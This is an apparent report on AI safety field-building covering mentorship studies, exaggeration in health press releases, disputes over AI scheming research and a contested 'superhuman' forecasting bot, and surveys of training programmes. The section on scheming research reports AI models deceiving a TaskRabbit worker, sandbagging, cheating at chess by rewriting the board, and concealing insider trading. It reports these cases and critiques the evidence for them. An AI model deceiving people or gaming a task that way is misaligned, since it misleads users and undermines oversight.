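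Xing, Fan and colleagues studied trainees in chemistry, physics and neuroscience in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (2022). They counted a trainee as surviving in academia if he or she later trained at least one student. In the 1990s, the survival rate of trainees from the largest quarter of groups was 30 to 40% lower than that of trainees from the smallest quarter. Among the survivors, those from large groups went on to have more students and more citations.

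Looking only at survivors can therefore make a poor programme look good. Suppose half of the trainees from small groups survive and train an average of four students each, while a third of those from large groups survive and train an average of five. Survivors from large groups train more students each, but small groups produce two future students per original trainee and large groups fewer than 1.7.

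Trainees with more productive mentors were also less likely to stay in academia, even after Xing and colleagues allowed for group size. This is the most direct evidence in these studies against choosing mentors for their output. It conflicts with the Dutch finding that students of active researchers drop out less, perhaps because the Dutch study measured whether students finished their degrees. Xing and colleagues would count someone who finished and took a good job in industry as a failure, but in AI safety, where many trainees hope to work at a company, that would often be a success.

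In large groups, the survivors had written more papers with their mentor than the people who left had, but small groups showed no such difference. Xing and colleagues take this as a sign that mentors in large groups focus on a few people, although mentors may instead write more papers with students who are already doing well.

### Whose agenda the trainee works on

A supervisor who chooses a trainee's problem may choose one that serves the supervisor, such as a missing experiment for their next paper. That experiment is attractive because it is well defined and somebody certainly wants the answer, but it may teach the trainee very little about finding problems. Trainees can also leave believing that their mentor's approach is the only serious one. The risk is greatest when a whole programme works on its host's research, as Redwood Research's REMIX did.

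Mentors may not notice, because they tend to approve of people who resemble them. Ma and colleagues cite a study of 62 highly productive mentors. The protégés these mentors named as most successful overwhelmingly had careers nearly identical to the mentors' own. A programme that asks mentors which trainees did best will partly measure agreement with the mentor.

Ma and colleagues found that protégés were more likely to win prizes if they worked on different topics from their mentor's and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Going from no shared papers to all of them would lower the odds of a prize by about 78% according to their text and about 94% according to their table. But the share covers the protégé's whole career, so some of this association would appear even if writing with a mentor had no effect. A protégé who writes five papers with a mentor has a share of 50%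 if they stop at ten papers in total and 2.5% if they continue to 200. Someone who writes 200 papers is more likely to win a prize anyway.

Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only papers from the training period, plus up to three years for publication delays. Among trainees who published in highly cited journals at all, those whose share of papers with their mentor was ten percentage points higher published about 4% less in those journals over the next five years. Over twenty years the difference was about 2%. So dependence on a mentor may do some harm, but much less than it appears to in the prize data. This is consistent with Xing and colleagues' finding that trainees with more joint papers did better, because a trainee can have more joint papers but a lower share of them, as with six out of ten compared with three out of three.

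Leaving the mentor's topics immediately does not look wise either. In a separate analysis, Zeng and colleagues measured what share of their training topics people kept in the first three years after training, and counted their papers in years four to ten. People who had kept ten percentage points more of their topics published about 4% more, and those who had kept ten percentage points more of their old co-authors published about 5% more. People may do best when they build on what they know and branch out later, though someone who publishes more in the first three years will also tend to repeat more topics and co-authors.

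Encountering a different way of thinking may help too. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. The postdoctoral mentor mattered more, and researchers who combined both mentors' ideas were more likely to stay in academia.

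A newcomer with thirteen weeks can't develop an independent agenda and will usually do better with a problem the mentor already understands. The mentor is also likely to spend more time on a project that advances their own work. This becomes a danger when the trainee's next two positions are also on the mentor's agenda, which is most likely in a combined organization that trains people in order to hire them.

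## Whether research institutions keep their outreach accurate

Researchers who explain their findings to the public may favour those findings, just as a mentor may steer a trainee towards work that serves the mentor. Doing research will reduce hype only if researchers' knowledge of the evidence outweighs their interest in promoting their own work. University press releases about health research are a good test of this, because researchers usually have to approve them and several teams have compared them with the original papers.

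### From paper to headline

A finding passes through several people before it reaches the public. Researchers write a paper, and a journal's editors and reviewers decide whether to publish it. A press officer then drafts a short release in discussion with the researchers, and universities rarely issue one without a scientist's approval. A journalist writes a story, often in a hurry and largely from the release, and a sub-editor, who is further from the research, adds the headline. The researchers usually have no control over the story or the headline.

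Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the original papers and 668 related news stories. They looked for three ways of going beyond the paper: giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and applying a study of animals, cells or simulations to people. For example, they counted a release as exaggerated if it announced that wine increases the risk of cancer when the paper reported only that wine drinkers had more cancer.

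| Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after any other release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

By these figures, roughly 70 to 85% of the exaggerated stories followed a release with the same kind of exaggeration. This is a correlation too, as Sumner and colleagues acknowledge. Some papers may be so easy to exaggerate that journalists might do it without reading the release. But other research shows that releases are the main source of science news, so they probably cause much of the exaggeration.

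Sumner and colleagues assign scientists most of the responsibility because scientists approve the press releases. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists admitted that releases about their own work went further than they thought the science justified. These scientists had noticed the hype, so a lack of knowledge does not explain why they let it through.

Universities may have believed that exaggeration wins coverage. Newspapers picked up exaggerated releases more often, by about 7 percentage points for each of the three kinds of exaggeration, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Coverage is one of the quickest forms of feedback on outreach, but a university with about 23 releases a year could not have learned from its own records whether exaggerating helped.

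The universities' rates of exaggeration ranged from 11% to 50%, but chance alone would typically produce a range about that wide if every university had issued 23 releases and had the same underlying rate of 36%. The range is therefore little evidence that some universities had much better procedures. The study shows that approval by researchers is not enough to prevent hype, but it had no comparison group of releases that no scientist had approved, so approval may still prevent some.

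Exaggeration can also start in the newsroom. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examined news on the website of the German physicians' official journal. Of 100 headlines with a matching press release, 78 stated without qualification that one thing caused another, but only 32 of the 78 matching releases did so. The news desk made these unqualified claims even though, like a specialist outreach organization, it was writing about other people's results and had no findings of its own to promote.

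### Exaggeration in the paper itself

Sumner and colleagues judged each press release against its paper, so a release that faithfully repeated the paper's exaggeration counted as accurate. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for spin both in 70 releases about randomized trials of medical treatments and in the papers themselves. They defined spin as reporting that emphasizes a treatment's benefit, intentionally or not. A typical example is claiming that two treatments work equally well when the trial only failed to find a difference.

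Yavchitz and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the abstracts and in 47% of the press releases. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases for papers whose abstracts contained it, compared with 7 of the 42 other releases. After they allowed for trial size and journal type, spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release.

The spin seems to have affected readers' conclusions. Assessors who read the full papers judged the treatment beneficial in 54% of the trials, compared with 79% for assessors who read only the releases. Spin is partly a matter of opinion, though, and two reviewers working separately agreed only moderately about where it occurred.

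Spin appeared in 48% of the 40 releases written by press officers and 47% of the other 30, which were written by companies or institutions. With so few releases, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction, so this is weak evidence that the rate of spin doesn't depend on who writes the release.

The abstracts are more informative because researchers write them without help from a press office, and reviewers, who are usually active researchers, read them before publication. Of the 33 releases with spin, 26 described a paper whose abstract already had it. An outreach team that copied its wording from the abstract would have repeated most of the spin, and asking the paper's authors to approve the text would probably not have helped. To catch it, someone else would have had to compare the paper's conclusions with its results.

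### A rule about wording

If researchers allow exaggeration even when they recognize it, an organization might do more good by changing its editorial rules. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested such changes in a randomized trial. Nine British press offices sent them 312 draft press releases. For some, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the type of study, using cautious words such as "may" or "is linked to" for correlations and allowing direct claims for experiments. For others, they suggested adding a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant change of wording, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

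The first rule had a small effect. Among releases assigned to it, 56% of the resulting news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 52% for other releases. The main claims in the stories did not improve significantly. One reason is that the press offices accepted only 41% of the suggested headline changes and 60% of the changes to main claims. Another is that many drafts in every group were already cautious.

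Adams and colleagues found a much larger gap when they instead compared releases by their final wording. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it did not. This comparison was not randomized, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between careful press offices and the rest.

The two methods gave similar estimates of how often news stories picked up an added sentence about cause and effect. The suggestions raised the share of releases with such a sentence from 17% to 40%, and the share of news stories with one rose from 10% to 15%. Dividing the second increase by the first suggests that an added sentence reached about one story in five. In the comparison by final wording, 20% of stories included the sentence if the release had it, and almost none did otherwise. The increase from 10% to 15% was not statistically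 significant, so the agreement may be partly luck. Neither method showed that more cautious releases got less coverage.

To apply these rules, an editor has to recognize whether a study was an experiment, but doesn't need to do research on wine or cancer. An AI safety organization could adopt similar rules. Its writers might have to state in any headline about a model's bad behaviour whether the researchers had told the model to behave that way, and in any claim about forecasting whether the events had already happened. A specialist organization could apply both rules without employing any active researchers, although somebody would need enough training to find this information in a technical paper.

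British press offices had already begun to improve their releases before the trial. In 2014 and 2015, fewer than 10% of their releases about observational studies warned readers about inferring causes, compared with over 30% of the drafts in the trial before anyone suggested changes. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) also reports an improvement. The timing does not prove that the earlier research caused it. If it did, research improved outreach in this case, but the research was about press releases, not health.

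### Claims that AI systems scheme

AI safety researchers often publish their results on a blog or social media, without a journal or a press office. This gives them more control over the public wording than a university scientist has, and fewer people check it before publication.

One subject they have published on this way is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence for scheming up to mid-2025. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited had yet passed peer review. Summerfield, Luettgau and their ten co-authors all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

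They compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers recorded such moments but did not work out how often an impressive combination would occur by chance. They had raised her like a child, and the woman who trained Koko the gorilla called herself Koko's mother. The psychologist Herbert Terrace was also an enthusiast at first, and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But he recorded every session, counted the signs and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

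Terrace's story is good evidence that an active researcher can correct a field's exaggerations, including his own. It is also evidence that close involvement is not enough, since the other trainers became less objective over years with their animals. Terrace differed from them mainly in his method, which was to count every sign. That is closer to an editorial rule than to the tacit knowledge that the practitioners' case relies on.

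Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking proper comparisons, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language. For example, in one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 posed as a blind person and got a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Later accounts often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

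A study of sandbagging, where a model deliberately hides its abilities, shows why comparisons matter. The researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They concluded that governments and developers should take sandbagging seriously, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and treated its choice of the wrong one as a sign of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model given conflicting goals about which of two desserts to recommend would behave the same way without alarming anyone.

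They accept some of the results. In one study of chess, OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and they agree that this supports the claim that it often cheats. But they object to the study's broader definition of cheating, which included unexpected moves that may have just been bad ones.

They attribute these problems partly to social causes. A small, overlapping group wrote most of the papers, and its members belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. These researchers sincerely worry about AI, which could lead them to see danger in ambiguous behaviour. This motive differs from a university's wish for publicity, and it would also affect specialist organizations whose staff share the worry.

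Defenders of this research could reply that an unrealistic scenario can still answer an important question. If nobody knows whether a model would ever deceive its user under pressure, one clear case settles it. Engineers also test products under conditions most customers will never meet. This is a good defence of claims about what a model can do, but a weak one of claims about how often it will do it. Critics also cannot show that a particular result is wrong by pointing to the researchers' motives. Summerfield and colleagues themselves think scheming is possible in theory, and they praise the field for sharing its code and data.

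Some of the researchers had stated the limits of their results. A study in which a model concealed insider trading called its result an existence proof and drew no conclusion about how often this would happen. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned at the start of a note on whether models recognize tests that it was less rigorous than a published paper. Other people still cited such results as firmer than they were, so a warning in the original does not guarantee an accurate public account. Similarly, when a press release included a caveat, only about one news story in five repeated it.

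### A superhuman forecaster

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a combined organization because it both does technical research and addresses policymakers and the public. In September 2024 it announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to search for news articles and estimate the probability of future events. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested the bot on 177 questions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, with a margin of 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. They reasoned that crowds are mostly superhuman at forecasting, so a bot that matches a crowd is superhuman too. Within two days, a social media thread announcing the result had more than half a million views.

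The bot had made its forecasts about events that were already over. This is a fair test only if neither the model nor its search results contain information from after the date of the forecast, and critics soon found reasons to doubt that. One reader of *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, searched for one of the announcement's own examples, an Israeli attack on Iran. The first article he found was dated August 2022 but included updates from April 2024. Another reader noted that search engines may rank old articles higher if their predictions came true, which would give the bot a hint even if nobody had edited the articles.

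The most serious criticism came from Danny Halawi, who had published his own research on AI forecasting earlier that year. He ran the CAIS code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023 and compared the Brier scores, where

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²,

and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.141 and the bot 0.195, almost exactly halfway between the crowd and the person who always answers 50%. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew about an event from the end of October 2023, later than CAIS had assumed. One reader wanted somebody else to repeat his test before trusting it.

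Other faults took no expertise to find. The bot gave Iran a 35% chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30% before 2040, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reports that, when asked about Próspera, a small settlement in Honduras, the bot gave the same 35% chance to a population of 1,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Members of the public could run these checks because CAIS had put the bot online for free, and the blog credited CAIS for doing so.

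CAIS did not withdraw the claim, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, defended it publicly. The LessWrong version describes the bot slightly more softly, as superhuman "in a similar sense" to a crowd. Both versions explain that "superhuman" means roughly as accurate as a crowd, and both list several weaknesses, but leaked information is not among them. Metaculus offered to pay the running costs if CAIS entered a bot in its contest on future events, where no answer could leak. Some readers wanted an immediate retraction, while another thought that researchers deserved more than a day to examine criticism. Wanting more than a day was reasonable, but CAIS's own page still called the bot superhuman in June 2026.

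The critics also had commercial interests and made mistakes. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* reviewed four papers, including the one from CAIS, and found all of them misleading in some way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and admitted that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. FutureSearch also misread how CAIS had calculated its results, and removed that criticism after readers objected.

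In one of the other papers, two sets of forecasts counted as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd in that study scored 0.19, so by this standard it was only as good as someone who always answered 50%, which scores 0.25. FutureSearch thought Halawi, who had found the most serious fault in CAIS's claim, was too generous to his own system. It considered his paper the best of the four but criticized the abstract for describing the system as nearing the crowd. The gap was 0.03, and by the paper's own standard a gap of 0.02 was large.

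AI forecasting has since improved a great deal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best systems were slightly behind the best human forecasters and would catch up in about six months. CAIS had presented its bot as an answer to the forecaster Nate Silver, who expected superhuman forecasting to take 15 or 20 years. His estimate now looks much too long. But progress after 2024 doesn't make the results of CAIS's test reliable, because the test may have leaked the answers.

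### Disputes since 2024

A similar argument took place in 2026 over the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasting. The institute had earlier reported that when it showed GPT-4.5 prediction market prices, the model's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994, so the model was doing little more than copying. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment complains that a newer post from the institute about AI forecasting leaves this finding out. Good Judgment sells forecasts by skilled humans, so it has a commercial reason to doubt AI forecasters. But its complaint is easy to check, and the evidence for it comes from the institute's own earlier research.

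The *AI 2027* scenario led to a more productive exchange in 2025. A physicist who writes under a pseudonym found several errors in the model behind its forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers. Two of the forecasters replied that they would fix most of the errors, paid the critic a $500 bounty and accepted that the changes might shift their median date significantly. They still considered superhuman AI programmers by 2027 a serious possibility. The critic was a trained researcher but did not work on AI, which suggests that general skill in mathematical modelling can sometimes substitute for experience in AI research.

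### Knowledge against interest

In all these AI disputes, the public criticism came from outside the organization that made the claim. Many of the critics did closely related research. Halawi built forecasting systems, and UK AI Security Institute staff study how AI models behave. Researchers seem to notice hype, but these examples mostly show them noticing it in other people's work.

This could be a selection effect. If a colleague at CAIS had stopped a misleading announcement the month before, nobody outside would have heard about it. Counting how often internal checking succeeds would require a record of drafts, because published mistakes show only its failures. The British press releases are better evidence because Sumner and colleagues did not choose them for being controversial, and about a third of them exaggerated in each way even though the scientists had approved them.

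A checker has to recognize an exaggeration and be willing to object to it. Suppose the researchers behind a result recognize 80% of the exaggerations in a draft about it but object to only 30% of those. They will catch 24%. An outside expert who recognizes 60% and objects to 90% of those will catch 54%. These numbers are invented, but the scientists who admitted that their releases went too far suggest that willingness to object can be the weaker of the two. More research experience would improve only the ability to recognize exaggerations. A rival may be more willing to object, but may also object to claims that are true.

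Outside critics are at a large disadvantage because they usually see a claim only after the public does. Halawi's results could not reach everyone who had seen the original thread. An organization can avoid this delay by sending a draft to a competent rival before publication. In CAIS's case, a reviewer who knew about leaked information might have found the problem in an afternoon, and following the rule about events that had already happened would at least have warned readers.

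Researchers at a combined organization are probably most useful when its outreach covers other people's findings. They understand the work and have less reason to promote it, although they may share a belief that makes them welcome an alarming result. When the organization announces its own results, it has the most to gain from publicity, and its researchers can do little to offset their own interest. A specialist organization rarely has its own results to announce, but it still wants an audience, and it may have nobody who can tell when an abstract claims more than the data support. It could pay an outside researcher to read each script, as long as the researcher had no part in the work and could delay publication.

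## What AI safety training programmes have measured

AI safety programmes rewrite their courses more often than universities do, where a course can go for years with few changes. Few universities publish every revision, but AI safety programmes put much of their material online, so it is fairly easy to find out who wrote their courses and who teaches them. Several programmes have also published surveys of their participants.

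### Who wrote the courses

BlueDot's first course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, began after an organizer noticed a problem with a casual reading group on technical AI safety papers in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and stopped coming, while experienced members kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot, started work on a structured curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, Ngo says he designed the curriculum and Erwan ran the programme, which had grown to about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, introduces Ngo as an OpenAI researcher and former DeepMind research engineer.

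Ngo also taught the first version of the curriculum in early 2021, when he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led a group of five for seven weeks. The ten participants led local AI safety groups and were there partly to learn to facilitate later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum significantly.

ARENA also started from researchers' material. O'Rourke and McDougall (2023) say in *ARENA 2.0* that they drew on a deep learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton, Redwood Research's bootcamp and feedback from ARENA's first round. Much of their chapter on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, came from material Neel Nanda had published for anyone to use. Nanda now leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind.

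Researchers wrote most of the early material for two of the field's best-known specialist programmes. This fits the claim that research helps people write curricula, but the field was new and had few textbooks, so hardly anyone else could have written the courses. These programmes also show that a specialist organization can use a curriculum written by a researcher without running a research group.

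### Teaching someone else's material

The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp tested how well ARENA's material worked outside ARENA. In the summer of 2025, a mathematics doctoral student who had attended ARENA and a computer science undergraduate used the material to teach 12 people. Participants studied remotely for five weeks, then spent a sixth working on projects together in Finland.

The mathematician did most of the teaching and was available online for three or four hours a day. He wrote a guide explaining why each part of the course mattered and which mistakes to avoid, and expanded one of ARENA's exercises into a two-hour writing workshop. ARENA's staff gave advice and shared their computing setup. Participants lived in time zones from East Asia to the American West Coast and seldom worked together, but they got a lot of help from AI models.

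Most of the problems the organizers reported were practical. They had not agreed who was responsible for what, two guest speakers forgot their talks, and the computing account ran out of money one night, so several people lost their experiments. An established researcher could easily have made the same mistakes. The organizers measured learning with ARENA's self-ratings, so even a direct comparison with ARENA would mainly compare participants' confidence.

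Other groups have reused courses in the same way. ML4Good, another bootcamp, asked to use parts of ARENA's material. A 2023 guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism pointed organizers to Ngo's curriculum and to a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour session.

The people who teach for a research organization aren't necessarily researchers. Bergal describes a student whom Redwood offered a job as a teaching assistant at its bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship at Redwood and helped start his career, but during the bootcamp he was teaching material he had only recently learned.

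BlueDot Impact promises that an AI safety expert will lead every discussion in *Technical AI Safety*, its free 30-hour course. An expert could be an active researcher, a former researcher or a specialist who reads widely, so the promise does not show which kind BlueDot thinks its participants need.

The people who write a course evidently don't have to teach it, but they do need to hear what happens in class. In 2023, ARENA's participants gave the structure of the interpretability chapter a median rating of 9 out of 10, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and 5 for training large models. O'Rourke and McDougall thought a large part of the reason was that they had tested the later chapters on fewer learners. They also saw a need for more feedback from people who knew those subjects, and planned to ask for it.

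### Keeping the material current

ARENA says that methods in AI safety can become obsolete within months. Its largest expansion so far, announced in February 2026 in *New ARENA material*, is eight sets of exercises that take one or two days each. Most of them guide students through repeating the experiments in recent papers. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the five sets that form a new chapter on alignment science. ARENA used the new material in its next round, which began about three months later.

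Some of the exercises teach what researchers learn from failure. In one, students work out why an attempt to steer a model by changing its internal activity failed. In another set, students take two well-known demonstrations of apparent misbehaviour and test whether the model had simply misunderstood, which is much the same check that Summerfield and colleagues wanted from research on scheming. Researchers can therefore write down at least some of the knowledge that the former field-builder on LessWrong thought people could gain only through their own disappointments, and someone who never ran the failed experiment can teach it.

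This way of updating a course depends on a busy person's spare time. The announcement's author says they will not write more material in the short to medium term and invites others to contribute. ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026. Its head teaching assistant had already written new exercises on reinforcement learning, and its programme lead had written some on AI control, which is about using a model safely even if it might be working against its users. ARENA reports that participants in the next round singled out both the control material and McDougall's chapter for praise.

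Researchers who write a course may also devote too much of it to their own subject. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall worried that interpretability took up so much of the course. They gave practical reasons for this, including that newcomers can study interpretability without much computing power, but they also thought that material like ARENA's was partly why so many newcomers chose it. Three years later, a participant asked whether ARENA should cut back on interpretability because the industry's priorities had changed. ARENA would probably score high on Biasi and Ma's measure of how current a syllabus is, but that measure would not show whether the course was too narrow.

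Some public records of revisions show more than others. An archived copy of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* has a notice that it is obsolete and a link to the 2023 version. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment renamed the second session of its course from "Transformative AI and Current Trajectory" to "Trends & Timelines" but kept the same one-line description, which doesn't show how much the readings changed, if at all.

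ARENA's exercises are on GitHub, which stores each version of a file, so anyone could measure how long a new paper takes to enter the course and whether that changes once a full-time developer takes over from McDougall. This would be an easy way to test whether active researchers keep a curriculum more up to date, although it would cover only one course and the field's pace might change in the meantime.

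### ARENA's surveys

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. All 29 participants answered in the January to February 2026 round, as did all 26 who finished the May to June round, which one person left early. Neither round had a comparison group.

| Measure | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
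|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Testing language models, before and after | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Quality of teaching | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Enjoyment of the exercises | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.7 | 8.8 |

Participants felt they had learned a lot. Self-ratings are hard to interpret, though, because people who learn more about a subject may also raise their idea of what an expert can do. ARENA tried to allow for this by asking participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. The earlier group split about evenly between saying they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the later group, most said about right, some said too low and two said too high.

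ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could give participants a comparable one on the last day. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall planned to judge participants' final projects by their depth, originality, clarity and engineering. The 2026 reports still rely mainly on self-ratings.

ARENA greatly expanded the course between the two rounds in the table, and most of the ratings then fell. This is poor evidence of whether the new material made the course better or worse, because ratings also change a lot for other reasons. Average enjoyment was 9.3 in the fifth round, 8.9 in the sixth and 9.7 in the seventh, even though ARENA describes the sixth and seventh as essentially identical in structure. Participants in the eighth round also had to sleep without air conditioning during a heatwave, commute for 40 minutes and work in a crowded office.

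Participants in the later round guessed that they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn alone what ARENA taught them in four. One of them valued the speed less than the structure and motivation, which a specialist can provide just as well as a researcher can.

The later group took the course at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office where many people in the field work. They rated being there at 9.4, higher than the teaching, and many said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner. When ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 mentioned technical skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. So a specialist organization can get some of the benefits of working near researchers by holding its course in a shared office like this one.

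Counting ARENA participants with jobs would overstate the bootcamp's effect, because some of their careers had already started. At the end of the round, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety that would start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the bootcamp began. Six more were being considered for jobs, and two of those opportunities came directly from attending. Eight of the 26 participants had come to ARENA from AI safety work or fellowships.

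### Missing answers from ML Safety Scholars and MATS

Two older evaluations show how much results can depend on the people who don't answer. In summer 2022, the Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars, a ten-week online course in machine learning and its safety problems, mostly for undergraduates. Woodside, who managed it, reports that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out.

Every graduate completed the anonymous final survey, because they had to confirm doing so to receive the last part of their stipend. Of the 63 graduates, 44 (70%) said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one thought it was less important. The 41 people who had left the course were not asked. Depending on how they would have answered, the share among all 104 participants could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. Woodside points out this bias himself.

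The course also had a final exam, and most students did well on it. Graduates who had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group did not get significantly better grades. But with 63 people, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.25 to be statistically significant, and the students who struggled most may have already left.

Partway through the summer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, suggested that students read published papers, summarize them and identify a strength and a weakness in each. This exercise was one of the most popular parts of the course, and many students later said that it made research papers less intimidating. It is a clear example of a researcher improving training at his own organization, although an outside adviser could have made the same suggestion. The group discussions went badly because there were too few teaching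 assistants to lead them. Some students were in online rooms with people who had turned their cameras off.

MATS published a study of a smaller and more advanced group, the trainees who continued their research for another four months after the main programme. Fifty people applied for this extension in 2024 and 36 got places, based on their mentors' endorsements, their research plans and whether they had found their own funding. Sixteen people answered a survey at the end of the extension, and 18 answered another about five months later.

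About 75% of the trainees published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS says in one version that 57% of those who published had a paper accepted after peer review, which would be 43% of the whole group, and in another that 57% of the whole group did. Either would be a good result for a few months' work, but these trainees had already impressed their mentors.

Of the 18 trainees who answered the later survey, 61% were working full time on AI safety, 22% were doing some related work and 17% had no job. The share of all 36 trainees working full time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%, depending on what the other 18 were doing. Most trainees had wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of a trainee who planned to do so and succeeded. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a newer and broader figure from MATS, that 80% of people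 who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. The paper also says that little is known about what happens to participants in most other fellowships.

During the extension, mentors were less involved and trainees relied more on research managers, MATS staff who hold weekly meetings, help trainees set priorities and keep papers on schedule for conference deadlines. Most trainees found them very helpful, so part of a supervisor's work can be a separate job for someone who isn't running experiments. Some help still required knowledge of other people's research. In one case, nobody introduced new trainees early on to the former trainee whose work they were extending.

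### BlueDot's alumni

*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), by one of BlueDot's founders, reports that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%. Ngo wrote the course and other people ran it, so the result counts in favour of separating those two jobs. The figure doesn't show how many participants would have found such work anyway. They had signed up for a course on AI alignment, and the field was growing quickly while BlueDot tracked them.

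The newer figures are harder to reconcile. BlueDot Impact now says that hundreds of its more than 10,000 alumni work on making AI go well, which would be between 2 and 10%, while 80,000 Hours' figures imply about 14%. Many recent participants haven't had time to change careers, and a large open course probably attracts more people who are only curious, so the lower percentages are not evidence that the teaching has got worse.

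BlueDot also looks for promising people during its courses, introduces them to employers and fellowship organizers, and gives some of them small grants. This may be a very good use of staff time, but it means that a count of participants' jobs reflects the introductions and grants as well as the teaching.

### What people in the field say influenced them

Only a funder, Coefficient Giving, has asked the same question about many programmes at once. In 2023, it surveyed 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. Respondents could name up to four influences, without a list to choose from. Bergal reports the most common answers.

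| Influence | Number of people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood's bootcamps alone | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 | 2% |

These results partly reflect how many people each programme reaches, so they don't rank the programmes by quality. University groups exist on many campuses and reach thousands of students, while a bootcamp may take thirty people at a time. As an invented example, if 240 of the respondents had belonged to a university group and 12 had attended MATS, about a third of the group members and half of the MATS trainees would have named their programme as a top influence. Without the real attendance figures, nobody can tell which programme had more effect on each person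 it reached.

Age also matters because MATS was still new in 2023, and many respondents had chosen their careers before they could have applied. Redwood is only three answers ahead of MATS, so surveying a few different people could have reversed their order.

The funder also chose whom to survey, including staff at AI companies and important safety organizations, and people early in their careers whom it thought promising. This suited its purpose, which was partly to evaluate its own grants. Of the respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organization that the team was funding. But the survey left out people who took a course and then went into another field, so a programme that inspired a few people and discouraged many others could do well in it.

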